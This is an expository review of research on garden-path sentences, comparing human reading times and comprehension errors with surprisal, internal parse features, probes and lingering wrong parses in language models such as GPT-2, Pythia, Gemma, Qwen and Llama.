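Huang and colleagues also tested sentences with a plain grammatical error, such as "Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working immediately". No parse can make "stops" correct, yet the error slowed people by only 57 milliseconds, far less than the NP/Z and MV/RR sentences did, even though those are grammatical. The difference makes sense if people spend the extra time looking for a parse that works, which surprisal leaves out. Timkey and colleagues mention supporting evidence from eye tracking, in which surprisal accounts for the garden-path effect when people read straight on but greatly underestimates how often they go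 back to earlier words.

### Limiting the number of parses

Surprisal theory might still be right if people consider fewer parses than language models do. In the worked example, dropping the correct parse raised the surprisal of "was" from 5.6 to 10 bits. A model that keeps that parse would underestimate how surprising the word is to people who drop it, and that alone would make the model's predictions too small.

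Timkey and colleagues tested this idea with RNNGs because there is no direct way to set the number of parses in a model like GPT-2. At each word, a search procedure extends the RNNG's current parses and keeps only the $k$ most probable. The probability of the next word is the weighted sum over those $k$ parses. The researchers tried 12 values of $k$ between 1 and 1,000. They trained 20 models and concentrated on those trained on a 100-million-word collection that resembles the language a child encounters.

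The garden-path effect was smallest with a single parse, apparently the opposite of what the idea predicts. This was because the models often had a bad parse even for the control sentence, so the disambiguating word was surprising in both versions and the difference between them was small. The effect was largest with between 2 and 10 parses, which was enough for sensible parses of the control but few enough for the correct parse of the ambiguous sentence to drop out. With more parses, the effect fell and levelled off towards 1,000 parses.

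A set of 1,000 parses may not include both readings. Two parses might both have the girl feeding the lamb and differ only in whether a phrase such as "with the white fleece" will follow "the lamb". Timkey and colleagues found that the correct parse was often missing even from the full 1,000.

They therefore added two conditions that controlled the readings directly. In one, they removed every one of the 1,000 parses that fitted the correct reading. In the other, they made sure the correct parse was present. For "The suspect sent the file deserved further investigation", they replaced "sent" with "given", which allows only the correct parse. They then put "sent" back into the resulting parses and added these to the original set.

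The effects were larger when the correct parse was removed, as expected from the weighted sum. But after conversion to reading times, the predictions in both conditions were still orders of magnitude smaller than the human delays, for every value of $k$ and all three types of sentence. Timkey and colleagues conclude that the number of parses can't explain the gap. Even under the wrong parse, the RNNG gives the disambiguating word too high a probability, so removing the correct parse can't raise the surprisal enough to match the human delays. The surprisal can rise only to its value under the wrong parse, like the 10 bits in the worked example.

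In ordinary sentences, surprisal from the recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG) matched people's reading times better when the model kept more parses, with little improvement beyond about 25. If people have one fixed limit on the number of parses they keep, the limit that best fits ordinary sentences should also best fit garden-path sentences, but it did not.

Small garden-path effects like GPT-2's don't show that a model has kept both the correct and the incorrect reading. In this experiment, an RNNG that had only the incorrect reading also produced effects that were tiny by human standards.

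Yoshida and colleagues brought GPT-2's surprisal much closer to human reading times by training the model further on the times people took to read garden-path sentences. They then tested it on sentences with different ambiguous verbs and critical words. GPT-2 small's surprisal accounted for about 73% of the human delay for MV/RR and NP/Z, and 83% for NP/S. Training on MV/RR sentences alone raised the predicted delay for NP/S from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds, so the model hadn't just memorised one sentence pattern. The further training also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

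This shows that some set of next-word probabilities can account for most of the effect, but not that people's own predictions have those probabilities, because the model was trained on the delays that surprisal was supposed to explain. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that surprisal theory may be impossible to refute if researchers can train a model however they like. They did not examine how the training changed the model internally, so we can't tell from the larger surprisals whether the model handles the two parses differently.

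### Why two likely continuations don't show two parses

Aina and Linzen concluded from their counts that the models track several analyses at once. This describes the output fairly, but the weighted sum would also fit the output of a model with no internal parses.

If we list every way a model might continue "The employees understood the contract" and sort the list by whether "the contract" is a subject or an object, the total probability of each group is the weight of that parse. With these weights the formula holds automatically, whatever produced the continuations. The 27% that Aina and Linzen measured is such a weight, and they sorted the continuations with a parser outside GPT-2.

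Surprisal at a single word tells us even less. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, describe a way of dividing surprisal that makes this clear. Let $p_s$ be the weight of parse $s$ before the word and $p'_s$ its weight afterwards. Then

$$\text{surprisal}(w) = \sum_s p'_s \log_2 \frac{p'_s}{p_s} + \sum_s p'_s \log_2 \frac{1}{P(w\mid s)}$$

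The first sum measures how far the word shifts the weights of the parses, and the second measures how unexpected the word still is after that shift. In the worked example, the first is 2.9 bits and the second is 2.7, for a total surprisal of 5.6 bits. A model with a single parse, under which "was" has a probability of 0.0209, has the same surprisal without any change of parse, because its first sum is zero and its second is 5.6 bits. Similarly, "table" is a much more surprising ending than "cat" for "The dog chased the", although the grammar is the same.

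Zhou and colleagues propose predicting human reading times from the shift in the parses alone, leaving out the words. They report that a measure of this kind fits the garden-path data better than surprisal does. However, the measure's weights come from a separate parser that they trained to predict grammatical structure. The better fit is evidence about human reading, but it doesn't show whether a model trained only to predict words represents parses at all.

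Surprisal theory has the same uncertainty. Yoshida and colleagues point out that the theory can describe people's predictions without claiming that every parse with some probability is present in the mind. A person could then have just one parse and reanalyse when it fails, and surprisal would still describe the difficulty correctly. If the theory did require the competing parses to be present together, reanalysis would be unnecessary.

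Next-word predictions rule out some very simple explanations. Futrell and colleagues found that the choice between "scratched" and "struggled" affected the two larger LSTMs' predictions six words later. A table of which word follows which could not produce this effect, so the LSTMs must have carried information about the verb forward. They could have done this by keeping two parses or by leaving the role of a noun phrase open, and only evidence from inside the models can show which.

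## Rival parses inside Pythia and Gemma

Hanna and Mueller looked for both parses inside two transformers while the sentence was still ambiguous. They posted the study as a preprint in December 2024 and published it with the same results in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

### The sentences and the models

The study used 72 sentence openings, 24 for each of the three types (NP/Z, NP/S and MV/RR), adapted from earlier research on surprisal. Each stops just before the disambiguating word. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which makes "the bill" the object of "signed", or with "was", which makes "the bill" the subject of a new clause. Replacing "signed" with "rejected" or "arrived" gives the two unambiguous controls. Within each type, all openings have the same number of tokens and the same positions for the verb and final noun, so the researchers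 could compare one position across sentences.

The smaller model, Pythia-70m, has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, and about 70 million parameters. Gemma-2-2b has over 2 billion. Sparse autoencoders were already publicly available for both. Hanna and Mueller report most of their results for Pythia, although only Gemma could answer comprehension questions about the sentences.

The researchers measured a model's preference as the probability of one continuation minus the probability of the other. The continuations were a comma and "was" for NP/Z, and a full stop and "was" for NP/S and MV/RR. On ambiguous openings, Pythia favoured the object parse for NP/Z but the subject parse for NP/S. The controls moved the preference in the right direction, though "After the politician arrived the bill" only brought it close to zero. People would normally put a comma after "arrived", and with that comma the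 models favoured "was".

The measure failed for MV/RR. After "The woman shown the mail", Pythia's most likely next word was "to", which doesn't settle the parse, and both measured continuations had low probabilities. Hanna and Mueller therefore left this type out of the main analysis. Their evidence for parallel parses comes from the 48 NP/Z and NP/S openings.

### Scoring features by their effect on the next word

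In symbols, a sparse autoencoder computes the feature activations $f$ from an internal vector $x$, and the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ from $f$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training sets the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the vectors $b_e$ and $b_d$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training also pushes activations towards zero, so most features are inactive on any given word. Each Pythia autoencoder has 32,768 features.

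To find the features that matter, the researchers could set each one to zero and see how far the preference, $m$, changes. That would take a separate run of the model for every feature, so they used an estimate. The simplest version multiplies the feature's activation $a$ by the slope of the preference at that point:

$$\text{effect} \approx a \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

This estimate can be badly wrong when the slope varies. Suppose $m = a^2$ and $a = 2$. Setting the feature to zero lowers $m$ by 4, but the slope at 2 is 4, so the estimated drop is $4 \times 2 = 8$. The average slope between 0 and 2 is 2, which gives the correct drop of 4. Hanna and Mueller averaged the slope over ten steps between zero and the actual activation.

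For Pythia, they kept every feature with an estimated effect above 0.1 in either direction. These features form a *circuit*, a part of the model meant to account for its behaviour on a task. They then labelled each feature by hand, using the texts on which it was most active. They had tried having language models write the labels, but the models did poorly on grammatical features.

### From single words to clauses

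Most of Pythia's circuit for "After the politician signed the bill" consists of word detectors in the starting vectors and the lowest layers. Feature 8234 in layer 0, for example, is active only on "the". Slightly more general features respond to nouns or past-tense verbs.

Some of these features affect the preference for no obvious grammatical reason. "The" is equally compatible with both parses, yet the feature that detects it shifts the model's preference between the comma and "was". Hanna and Mueller see such effects as signs of shortcuts that have little to do with parsing. Many influential features were also active on words that came before any information relevant to either parse.

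Other features respond to "the" before an object or "the" before a subject. The model has not yet processed the noun, so these features in effect predict its role.

In the upper layers, the features correspond more closely to the two parses. Some respond to subject nouns and others to object nouns, though one object detector, feature 8505 in layer 4, also responds to nouns in prepositional phrases. Feature 14907 in the same layer responds to the ends of subordinate clauses. The clause that starts with "After" could end at "bill" under the object parse, but it ends at "signed" under the subject parse.

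This last feature is active wherever the clause *could* end, given the words so far. If it were active at both "signed" and "bill", the model might have two parses, or it might only have marked two places where a clause could end, which would be closer to leaving the parse open.

### How much of the model the circuits capture

A circuit may leave out features that matter. To check, the researchers set every feature outside it to zero and measured how much of the full model's preference remained. If $m(C)$ is the preference with only the circuit, $m(M)$ with the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ with all features set to zero, the circuit's *faithfulness* is the average over sentences of

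$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the two words' scores before the model converts them to probabilities. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1, and none of the four came close to that.

| Model | Sentence type | Features in circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | NP/Z | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | NP/S | 155 | 0.20 |
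| Gemma-2-2b | NP/Z | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2b | NP/S | 179 | 0.07 |

The NP/S circuit in Pythia recovers a fifth of the effect, about as much as earlier circuits of this kind did for subject–verb agreement. The NP/Z circuit's score of 3.48 means that its effect is about three and a half times the full model's, probably because it lacks features that reduce the effect. Hanna and Mueller suspect that many of these favour the object parse. As they lowered the threshold to include more features, faithfulness moved slowly and unevenly towards 1. Getting close took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

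The circuits had some help in reaching even these scores. The test kept all features in the starting vectors and layer 0 for Pythia, and in layers 0 to 2 for Gemma, whether or not they belonged to the circuit. It also used the same sentences the researchers had used to find the circuits.

An incomplete circuit can still contain features for both parses. But the circuits can't show how strongly the model represents one parse relative to the other, particularly for NP/Z, where many of the missing features may belong to the same parse.

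### Reversing the preferred parse

Hanna and Mueller next changed the labelled features directly. To make Pythia favour the subject parse of NP/Z openings, they set the subject detectors to 2.0 and the object detectors to zero at "bill", and the clause-end detectors to 2.0 at "signed" and zero at "bill". This made "was" more likely than the comma. For NP/S openings, they turned off the subject detectors and the features for verbs that introduce a clause, and turned the object detectors up to 2.0. The full stop then became more likely than "was". Changing an equal number of randomly chosen features had no effect.

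They repeated this on 7,952 NP/Z and 7,948 NP/S sentences from the larger collection that Huang and colleagues used to measure human reading times. Again the preference reversed and the random changes had no effect. The features had come from only 24 openings of each type, so this is good evidence that the features affect Pythia's predictions well beyond those examples.

The random control is weaker than it looks because most features are inactive on most words, so setting a random feature to zero usually changes nothing. A stronger control would alter features that are active in the sentence but unrelated to its parse.

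In Gemma, where activations are generally much larger, the researchers used a value of 100. This reversed the preference in NP/Z sentences. In NP/S sentences, the probability of a full stop, which fits the object parse, rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, while that of "was", the usual continuation, fell to one in a billion. The full stop was now more likely than "was", but other words had over 99% of the probability.

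These experiments show that the features can control which continuation is more likely, but not that the model had already represented both parses. Raising the subject detectors to 2.0 could introduce a subject parse that wasn't there before, and the researchers changed the features for both parses together. A stronger test would be to remove only the features for the less likely parse and check whether its continuation became less likely.

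The scores used to build the circuits come closer to this test, since they estimate the effect of setting one feature to zero when the input is ambiguous. An inactive feature scores zero, so every feature in the circuit must have been active on at least some sentences. The circuits contain features for both parses, but those features could have been active on different sentences.

### Are both parses active in the same sentence?

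Hanna and Mueller count a model as considering several parses if an ambiguous sentence activates features for more than one, such as a subject detector and an object detector at the final noun. They ran Pythia on the ambiguous openings and recorded the activations of the labelled features in layers 3 to 5. For both sentence types, the features for each parse had a mean activation between 0.27 and 0.41, and more than half of them were active. They conclude that Pythia explicitly represents both parses.

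The conclusion requires both sets of features to be active in the same sentence, and averages can hide whether they were. Suppose an object feature is active on a share $A$ of the sentences and a subject feature on a share $B$. The share on which both are active can be anywhere from

$$\max(0,\ A + B - 1) \quad\text{to}\quad \min(A, B)$$

If the subject and object features are each active on 60% of sentences, both may be active together on as few as 20%. The subject feature could be active on all 40% of the sentences where the object feature is inactive, which leaves only 20% where they overlap.

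| Each feature is active on | Smallest possible overlap | Overlap if unrelated | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of sentences | 0% | 16% | 40% |
| 51% | 2% | 26% | 51% |
| 60% | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| 80% | 60% | 64% | 80% |

The paper's figure is a percentage of features, so how much overlap it guarantees depends on how it was calculated. If the researchers calculated a percentage for each sentence and then averaged them, the same limit applies. For example, if the averages for the two parses are both 60%, they total 120%. A sentence with features for only one parse adds at most 100% to that total, and any other sentence adds at most 200%, so at least 20% of the sentences must have features for both parses. If both averages are barely above 50%, only one of the 24 sentences is guaranteed to have features for both.

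If they instead averaged each feature's activation over all the sentences and counted the features with a non-zero average, object and subject features might never be active in the same sentence. Half the sentences could activate only object features and the other half only subject features, and every feature would still count as active.

The paper reports only these averages, so it doesn't show that both parses are active in any single sentence. Some overlap seems likely, because without it one set of features would have to be inactive almost whenever the other was active. The code and data are public, so researchers could count the sentences in which both sets are active at the final noun.

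That count would also need a baseline, because the researchers ran this test only on ambiguous openings. If subject detectors were just as active at "bill" after "rejected", where "bill" has to be the object, their activity after "signed" would be weak evidence of a second parse.

### The parse probe

The other evidence for parallel parses comes from a probe designed for unfinished sentences, introduced in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022). The study examined two versions of GPT-2, starting with an older probe that estimates how far apart two words are in a parse. In "Even though the band left the party went on", this older probe linked "party" to "left" until "went" appeared. The vector at "went" was closer to the one at "party" than the vector at "left" was, so the probe recovered a different parse, even though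 the vectors at "left" and "party" stayed the same.

This older probe always returns a complete parse and gives no probabilities, so Eisape and colleagues built probes that imitate a parser working from left to right. The parser keeps a stack of the phrases it has built so far. At each step, it either attaches one of the top two phrases to the other or moves on to the next word. Once it has read "After the politician signed the bill", it can attach "the bill" to "signed" as its object, or move on and leave "the bill" free to become a subject.

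The best of these probes takes the vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the main words of the top two phrases and feeds them to a small neural network (an MLP). The network's output determines the probability of each action $a$:

$$P(a) \propto \exp\left(e_a^\top\,\mathrm{MLP}([h_1, h_2]) + b_a\right)$$

The three actions are attaching the first word to the second, attaching the second to the first, and moving on. Training fits $e_a$, $b_a$ and the network to hand-parsed sentences from the Penn Treebank. In tests, replacing "left" with "performed", which the researchers treated as a verb without an object, made the probe more likely to leave "the party" unattached. GPT-2's surprisals for the continuation in which "the party" is a subject changed correspondingly.

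Eisape and colleagues also used the probe to edit GPT-2. They repeatedly adjusted the internal vectors to raise the probe's probability for a chosen parse, then checked GPT-2's predictions. At layer 2 of the smaller model, adjusting towards the subject parse made the matching continuation about eight times as likely. (The paper equates this with 3 nats, but a factor of eight is 3 bits, and 3 nats is a factor of about 20.) Edits based on the other probes didn't have the expected effect. Eisape and colleagues describe even the successful effects as small in absolute terms. Hanna and Mueller object that the probe assumes a parsing method that a language model is unlikely to use.

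Hanna and Mueller nevertheless trained the same kind of probe on Pythia, and used it only to decide the relation between the verb and the final noun. For NP/Z openings, it mostly attached the noun as an object. For NP/S openings, it mostly moved on without attaching it. On average, the probe gave both parses moderate probability in every layer except the last, where it performed poorly in general.

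This is weaker evidence than the feature counts. The exponential in the formula is never zero, so the probe gives every option some probability whatever the model represents. The researchers tested the probe on the unambiguous controls. It usually favoured the right parse, though it did less well on NP/Z sentences such as "After the politician arrived the bill", and in most cases it still gave some probability to a parse that the sentence ruled out. Part of the split on ambiguous openings may therefore come from the probe rather than the model.

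The probe also assigned some probability to both parses when applied to the starting vectors, before attention had combined information from different words. It could only have been using information about the verb and noun individually, such as how readily "signed" takes an object.

Moving on doesn't always mean the noun is a subject, either. Once this parser attaches a noun to a verb, it can't add anything more to the noun. In "After the politician signed the bill that the senate had passed", the parser has to move on after "bill" to read the relative clause, even though the bill is what the politician signed. Some of the probability that Hanna and Mueller assign to the subject parse may therefore belong to an object parse with a longer noun phrase.

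These probabilities are also averages over sentences, so even an equal split could come from sentences in which only one parse had a substantial probability.

Hanna and Mueller found that the probe relied on some of the same features as Pythia's predictions. In layers 3 and 4, between 35% and 45% of the circuit's features were also among the most influential for the probe, whereas a random selection would include almost none. This overlap makes it more likely that the probe picks up information Pythia uses, but it also means that the features and the probe aren't two independent pieces of evidence.

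### Evidence from other models

Hanna and Mueller report the tests for parallel parses only for Pythia. Their Gemma results show that grammar-related features affect the model's predictions, but do not show how many of those features are active together. Timkey and colleagues cite the Pythia and GPT-2 studies as evidence that language models maintain several parses in parallel. Nobody appears to have repeated the tests in a larger model in 2025 or 2026.

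*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) studied how a much larger model handles garden-path sentences by examining the reasoning it writes before answering, not its internal workings. The study compared prompts containing sentences like "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion" with prompts that put the same content in a clearer order. The garden-path versions led to somewhat longer reasoning on average, with more extreme cases. The extra text shows that these versions were harder for the model, but it could come from comparing two parses, correcting a single wrong one, or commenting on the odd wording.

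In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues, including Mueller (2025), also question whether standard sparse autoencoders are the right tool for finding parses. They argue that these autoencoders treat each position as if it were independent of the others, although in the models they studied, earlier positions could account for up to 80% of the variation in a vector. Their alternative separates the part of the vector that can be predicted from earlier positions from the part that is new at the current word. They report that the predictable part captures the correct parse of garden-path sentences, while existing autoencoders have significant problems with these sentences. If so, the number of active features for each parse may depend partly on how the autoencoder divides up the vector.

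A transformer might also keep rival phrases without keeping two complete parses. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) studies transformers on an artificial, ambiguous grammar and compares their processing with the inside–outside algorithm, a standard way to handle ambiguity in parsing. The inside pass builds possible phrases, some of them wrong, from shorter ones, and the outside pass uses the surrounding text to judge them. Two parses can share most of their phrases, so a system that works this way can store "the politician" once and leave only the role of "the bill" undecided.

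## What remains of the wrong parse after the sentence is resolved

After reading "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods", many people believe that Bill hunted the deer. But "the deer" is the subject of "ran", and the sentence doesn't specify what Bill hunted. *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001) found that people often keep this belief from the wrong parse even when they have found the right subject for "ran". Researchers have since looked for the same mistake in language models.

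### Wrong answers from human readers

In the first experiments, students read 42 test sentences mixed with 92 unambiguous ones. After each sentence they answered a question such as "Did Bill hunt the deer?" and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The control sentences named something else that Bill hunted, as in "While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods". The table shows how often 36 students wrongly answered "yes" after reading whole sentences at their own pace.

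| Sentence | "the deer" | "the deer that was brown and graceful" |
|---|---|---|
| Garden path, the deer "ran into the woods" | 28.6% | 43.7% |
| Garden path, the deer "paced in the zoo" | 11.1% | 31.4% |
| Control with "the pheasant" | 10.7% | 16.3% |

In the first row, the students were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their correct ones, so they probably weren't guessing. They also made more errors when the ambiguous phrase was longer. Christianson and colleagues think this is because readers spend more time with the object parse before "ran" rules it out.

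Longer sentences might simply be harder, so the next experiment moved the noun instead. After "As Harry chewed the brown and juicy steak fell to the floor", 51% of answers to "Did Harry chew the steak?" were wrong. With "the steak that was brown and juicy", where the noun comes earlier, 73% were wrong. Reversing the clauses ("The steak fell to the floor as Harry chewed") prevents the garden path, and the noun's position then made almost no difference.

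The same students answered "Did the steak fall to the floor?" correctly about 90% of the time, so they had found a subject for "fell". This rules out the simplest explanation, that they never got past the first parse. They seem to have made the steak the subject of "fell" while keeping it as the object of "chewed".

### A surviving parse or a reasonable guess

A "yes" answer can also come from ordinary inference. If a man is hunting and the sentence mentions a deer, he is probably hunting the deer. This inference must explain many of the errors, because students wrongly answered "yes" 49% of the time when the clauses came in the opposite order, compared with 62% for the garden-path order.

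To block the inference, Christianson and colleagues used verbs such as "dress", "wash" and "bathe", which mean that people do something to themselves when there is no object. In "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", Anna dressed herself, even if she would be likely to dress a baby. Adding a comma after the verb reduced wrong answers from 57.3% to 11.5% for verbs like "dressed", and from 71.9% to 41.7% for verbs like "hunted". A comma adds no facts about Anna or the baby, so inference can't easily explain the drop of 46 percentage points for verbs like "dressed", although only 16 students took part.

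Garden paths therefore cause some of the errors, but researchers disagree about what survives of the wrong parse. Readers may build the correct parse, which then competes with the old one. Christianson and colleagues doubted this because the newer parse should have an advantage and the competition should make people less confident. They also considered whether readers merge two compatible meanings, since hunting a deer is a way of hunting something, but that can't explain the errors with "dressed", because dressing a baby is not a way of dressing oneself. They concluded that readers take "the deer" as the subject of "ran" but stop before removing it from its old place as an object. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013), in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, used eye tracking to distinguish kinds of incomplete reanalysis,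 and favoured competition between two parses.

Comprehension questions alone can't settle this. A reader could drop the object parse and still remember the conclusion that Anna dressed the baby.

### Repair and reanalysis in Gemma

Hanna and Mueller tested what happens to a model's earlier parse features once the sentence is complete, and they distinguish two strategies. In *repair*, from the disambiguating word onwards, the model continues to use some or all of the parse-specific features it computed earlier, such as subject and object detectors. In *reanalysis*, it relies only on neutral earlier features, such as word detectors, and may build new parse-specific features at later positions.

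Hanna and Mueller gave the models complete sentences and asked two questions about each. For "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the correct answer to "Did the boy smile?" is yes, and the correct answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, as Pythia-70m did. Gemma-2-2b scored 83.3% on NP/S sentences and 70.9% on NP/Z sentences, so they used Gemma for the rest of the test.

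These scores combine both questions, so we can't tell from them how often Gemma accepted the wrong parse. It did so in about 29% of the NP/Z sentences if it made the same number of errors on each question, and in 58% if it got every "yes" question right.

The researchers then looked for the features that influenced Gemma's choice between "yes" and "no". They compared this set, $C_2$, with the set behind its earlier next-word predictions, $C_1$:

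$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

The overlap was 0% for NP/S and 0.2% for NP/Z, which could mean a single shared feature out of about 500. The features that most influenced the answers were unrelated to either parse. Many favoured "yes" or "no", and those favouring "yes" often respond to phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course".

Changing the earlier features had little effect on the accuracy of Gemma's answers. Turning the subject detectors up and the object detectors off should have helped Gemma reject the wrong parse, and the reverse should have made it accept that parse more often. Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma doesn't repair its earlier parse to answer the questions. It doesn't seem to reanalyse the sentence as people might, either. They found no new grammatical features behind the answers, though they can't rule them out.

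The results show that Gemma makes little use of the earlier features for these answers, but the wrong parse may still be present. The vectors at "the chicken" don't change when the model reaches "smiled", so any object feature active there remains available to later positions. The feature lists are also incomplete, since a circuit that closely matched Gemma's next-word preferences would need over 1,000 features. Missing parse features could still affect the answers. An autoencoder might also use different features for the same grammatical information in a statement and in a question, in which case the overlap would be zero even if that information had carried over.

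### How other models answer the questions

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, summarise two earlier studies that differ on whether language models make the same errors as people on garden-path sentences. *BERT Shows Garden Path Effects* (Irwin, Wilson and Marantz, 2023) found that the masked model BERT misinterprets these sentences but makes different errors from people. *Incremental comprehension of garden-path sentences by large language models* (Li and colleagues, 2024) found errors similar to human ones in four models.

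Amouyal and colleagues gave people and models the same NP/Z sentences and questions. Each person saw only one test sentence, so practice couldn't affect the results. People answered questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?" correctly 95.4% of the time, but their average for questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" was only 37.0%. (The researchers counted "yes" as wrong, although for "hunted" the strictly accurate answer is "not necessarily".)

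One experiment prevented the garden path by reversing the clauses instead of adding commas. This clearly reduced people's errors with verbs like "washed". With verbs like "hunted" and a plausible object, the reduction fell just short of statistical significance, which suggests that inference causes many of those errors.

The models showed a similar pattern. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of the correct answer, "no", for sentences with plausible objects. The Qwen2.5 models are the versions trained to follow instructions, listed by number of parameters.

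| Model | "Hunted" type, garden path | "Hunted" type, reversed | "Washed" type, garden path | "Washed" type, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.0 | 6.9 | 0.1 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 2.6 | 27.9 | 10.7 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 13.6 | 33.8 | 35.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 35.8 | 42.6 | 60.7 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 22.9 | 33.4 | 50.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4 | 8.7 | 15.7 | 22.3 | 82.5 |
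| o1-preview | 68.0 | 43.6 | 91.7 | 99.2 |

The "washed" columns are the better test because the correct answer there is clearly "no". Larger Qwen models generally did better on these garden paths, although the largest did worse than the 32-billion-parameter model. The gap between the two clause orders fell from 63 points in the 3-billion-parameter model to 32 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. In every model family, the sentences that were hardest for larger models also matched more closely those that were hardest for people.

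The gap was less than 8 points for o1-preview. Its overall accuracy of 78%, the best in the study, understates how well it handled garden paths, because the average seems to include the reversed sentences. Its lowest score was on reversed "hunted" sentences, which contain no garden path. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better.

Amouyal and colleagues also asked the models to split each sentence in two, as in "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all the models split over 90% of the reversed sentences correctly, including the "hunted" type that so often led them to answer "yes". They evidently parsed those sentences correctly and added the inference when answering the question. They made more errors when splitting garden-path sentences. Inference can't explain this difference, because the reversed sentences contain the same words.

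A follow-up, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), covers seven kinds of difficult sentence, including four types of garden path. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, summarises the study as finding that difficulty persists across model sizes.

Ding also tested the effect of commas, using the sentences from Christianson and colleagues. Models wrongly answered "yes" much more often without the comma, and a longer ambiguous phrase increased the effect, as it does in people.

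### Effects on the next sentence

If the wrong parse itself survives, it should affect how people handle later sentences about other people and things. Ding describes an experiment by van Gompel and colleagues (2006) in which people read a garden-path sentence and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". Participants gave the verb an object in 33.6% of completions after a garden-path sentence and 29.1% after the version with a comma. This is better evidence for a surviving parse than answers to comprehension questions, because a mistaken belief about a man and a deer shouldn't affect how people complete a sentence about a nurse.

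Ding adapted the experiment for open models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters. After each sentence, a model processed a fragment from a different one. Ding measured how strongly the model preferred an object there:

$$L = \ln P(\text{While the nurse washed the baby,}) - \ln P(\text{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

The two strings differ only in the position of the comma. A higher $L$ means a stronger preference for "the baby" as the object of "washed".

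Comparing garden-path sentences with their comma versions, as the human study did, gives misleading results for models. After a garden-path sentence, up to 29% of the models' completions were also garden-path sentences without a comma, compared with at most 2.4% after the comma version. The first verb in these completions has no object, so seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models produced significantly fewer objects after a garden-path sentence than after its comma version.

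Ding therefore added two more sentences, in which "slept" replaced "hunted". "While the man slept the deer ran into the woods" lacks a comma too, but "slept" can't take an object. The effect of the wrong parse is then

$$A = \left(L_{\text{hunted}}^{\text{no comma}} - L_{\text{slept}}^{\text{no comma}}\right) - \left(L_{\text{hunted}}^{\text{comma}} - L_{\text{slept}}^{\text{comma}}\right)$$

The first bracket compares sentences that both lack a comma, so a general habit of omitting commas cancels out. Subtracting the second bracket removes any effect that "hunted" has even when a comma prevents the object parse.

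$A$ averaged 0.72, which roughly doubles the odds of an object. It was positive in all 22 models in this test, and reliably so in 21. The effect was only about a third larger for a sentence in which the deer really is the object ("While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods"). In text generated by 12 models, the wrong parse raised the share of completions with an object by an average of 5 percentage points.

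Ding chose this formula after looking at results from the first two models, so the later tests are important. On a new set of sentences, the effect was again positive in all 22 models but only about half as large.

Other controls suggest that part of the effect has a different cause. A model might learn to omit commas only after verbs that can take an object. Ding checked this with "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", in which "they" can't be an object. About two thirds of the effect depended on having a noun phrase that could be an object. Another control, "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", keeps the words "hunted the deer", but "the deer" can't be the object. It produced a median of 12% of the original effect, but 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and over half in two Qwen models. In those models, the word sequence alone seems to explain much of the effect.

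### Where the wrong parse remains

Ding patched vectors in nine models to locate the source of the effect. Replacing the vectors at "the deer" with those from the comma version, where the deer is already a subject, left 37% of the effect on average, and only about 1% in Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing the vectors at "ran into the woods" left the average effect unchanged. The models therefore get the wrong parse mainly from the vectors at "the deer", which they compute before reaching "ran".

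Vectors from "While the man slept the deer", which has no comma, also removed more than half of the effect in the seven models tested, so the patch does not work only by importing information about the comma. Vectors from the original object parse in a different context left most of the effect in place. When Ding replaced vectors only in the upper half of the network, the effect did not change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B, so later words in these two models must use the lower layers.

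The vectors at "ran into the woods" instead make the model more prepared for the correct parse in later garden-path sentences, especially if the first disambiguating word was very surprising. In the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models, replacing these vectors nearly doubled the wrong parse's influence on the next sentence, so the original vectors had been counteracting that influence. Both parses can therefore affect later text, through vectors at different positions.

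The effect on later text doesn't explain the wrong answers to comprehension questions. In the ten models that answered the control questions correctly, sentences that led to more wrong answers did not have a larger effect on the next sentence. This fits Hanna and Mueller's finding that Gemma uses different features for predicting words and for answering. It only partly fits Baars's idea that a losing reading can affect routine processing without access to the workspace, because the comma results show that the garden path does affect answers. Ding patched vectors only while measuring next-word predictions, so we don't know whether removing the wrong parse from "the deer" would also correct the answers.

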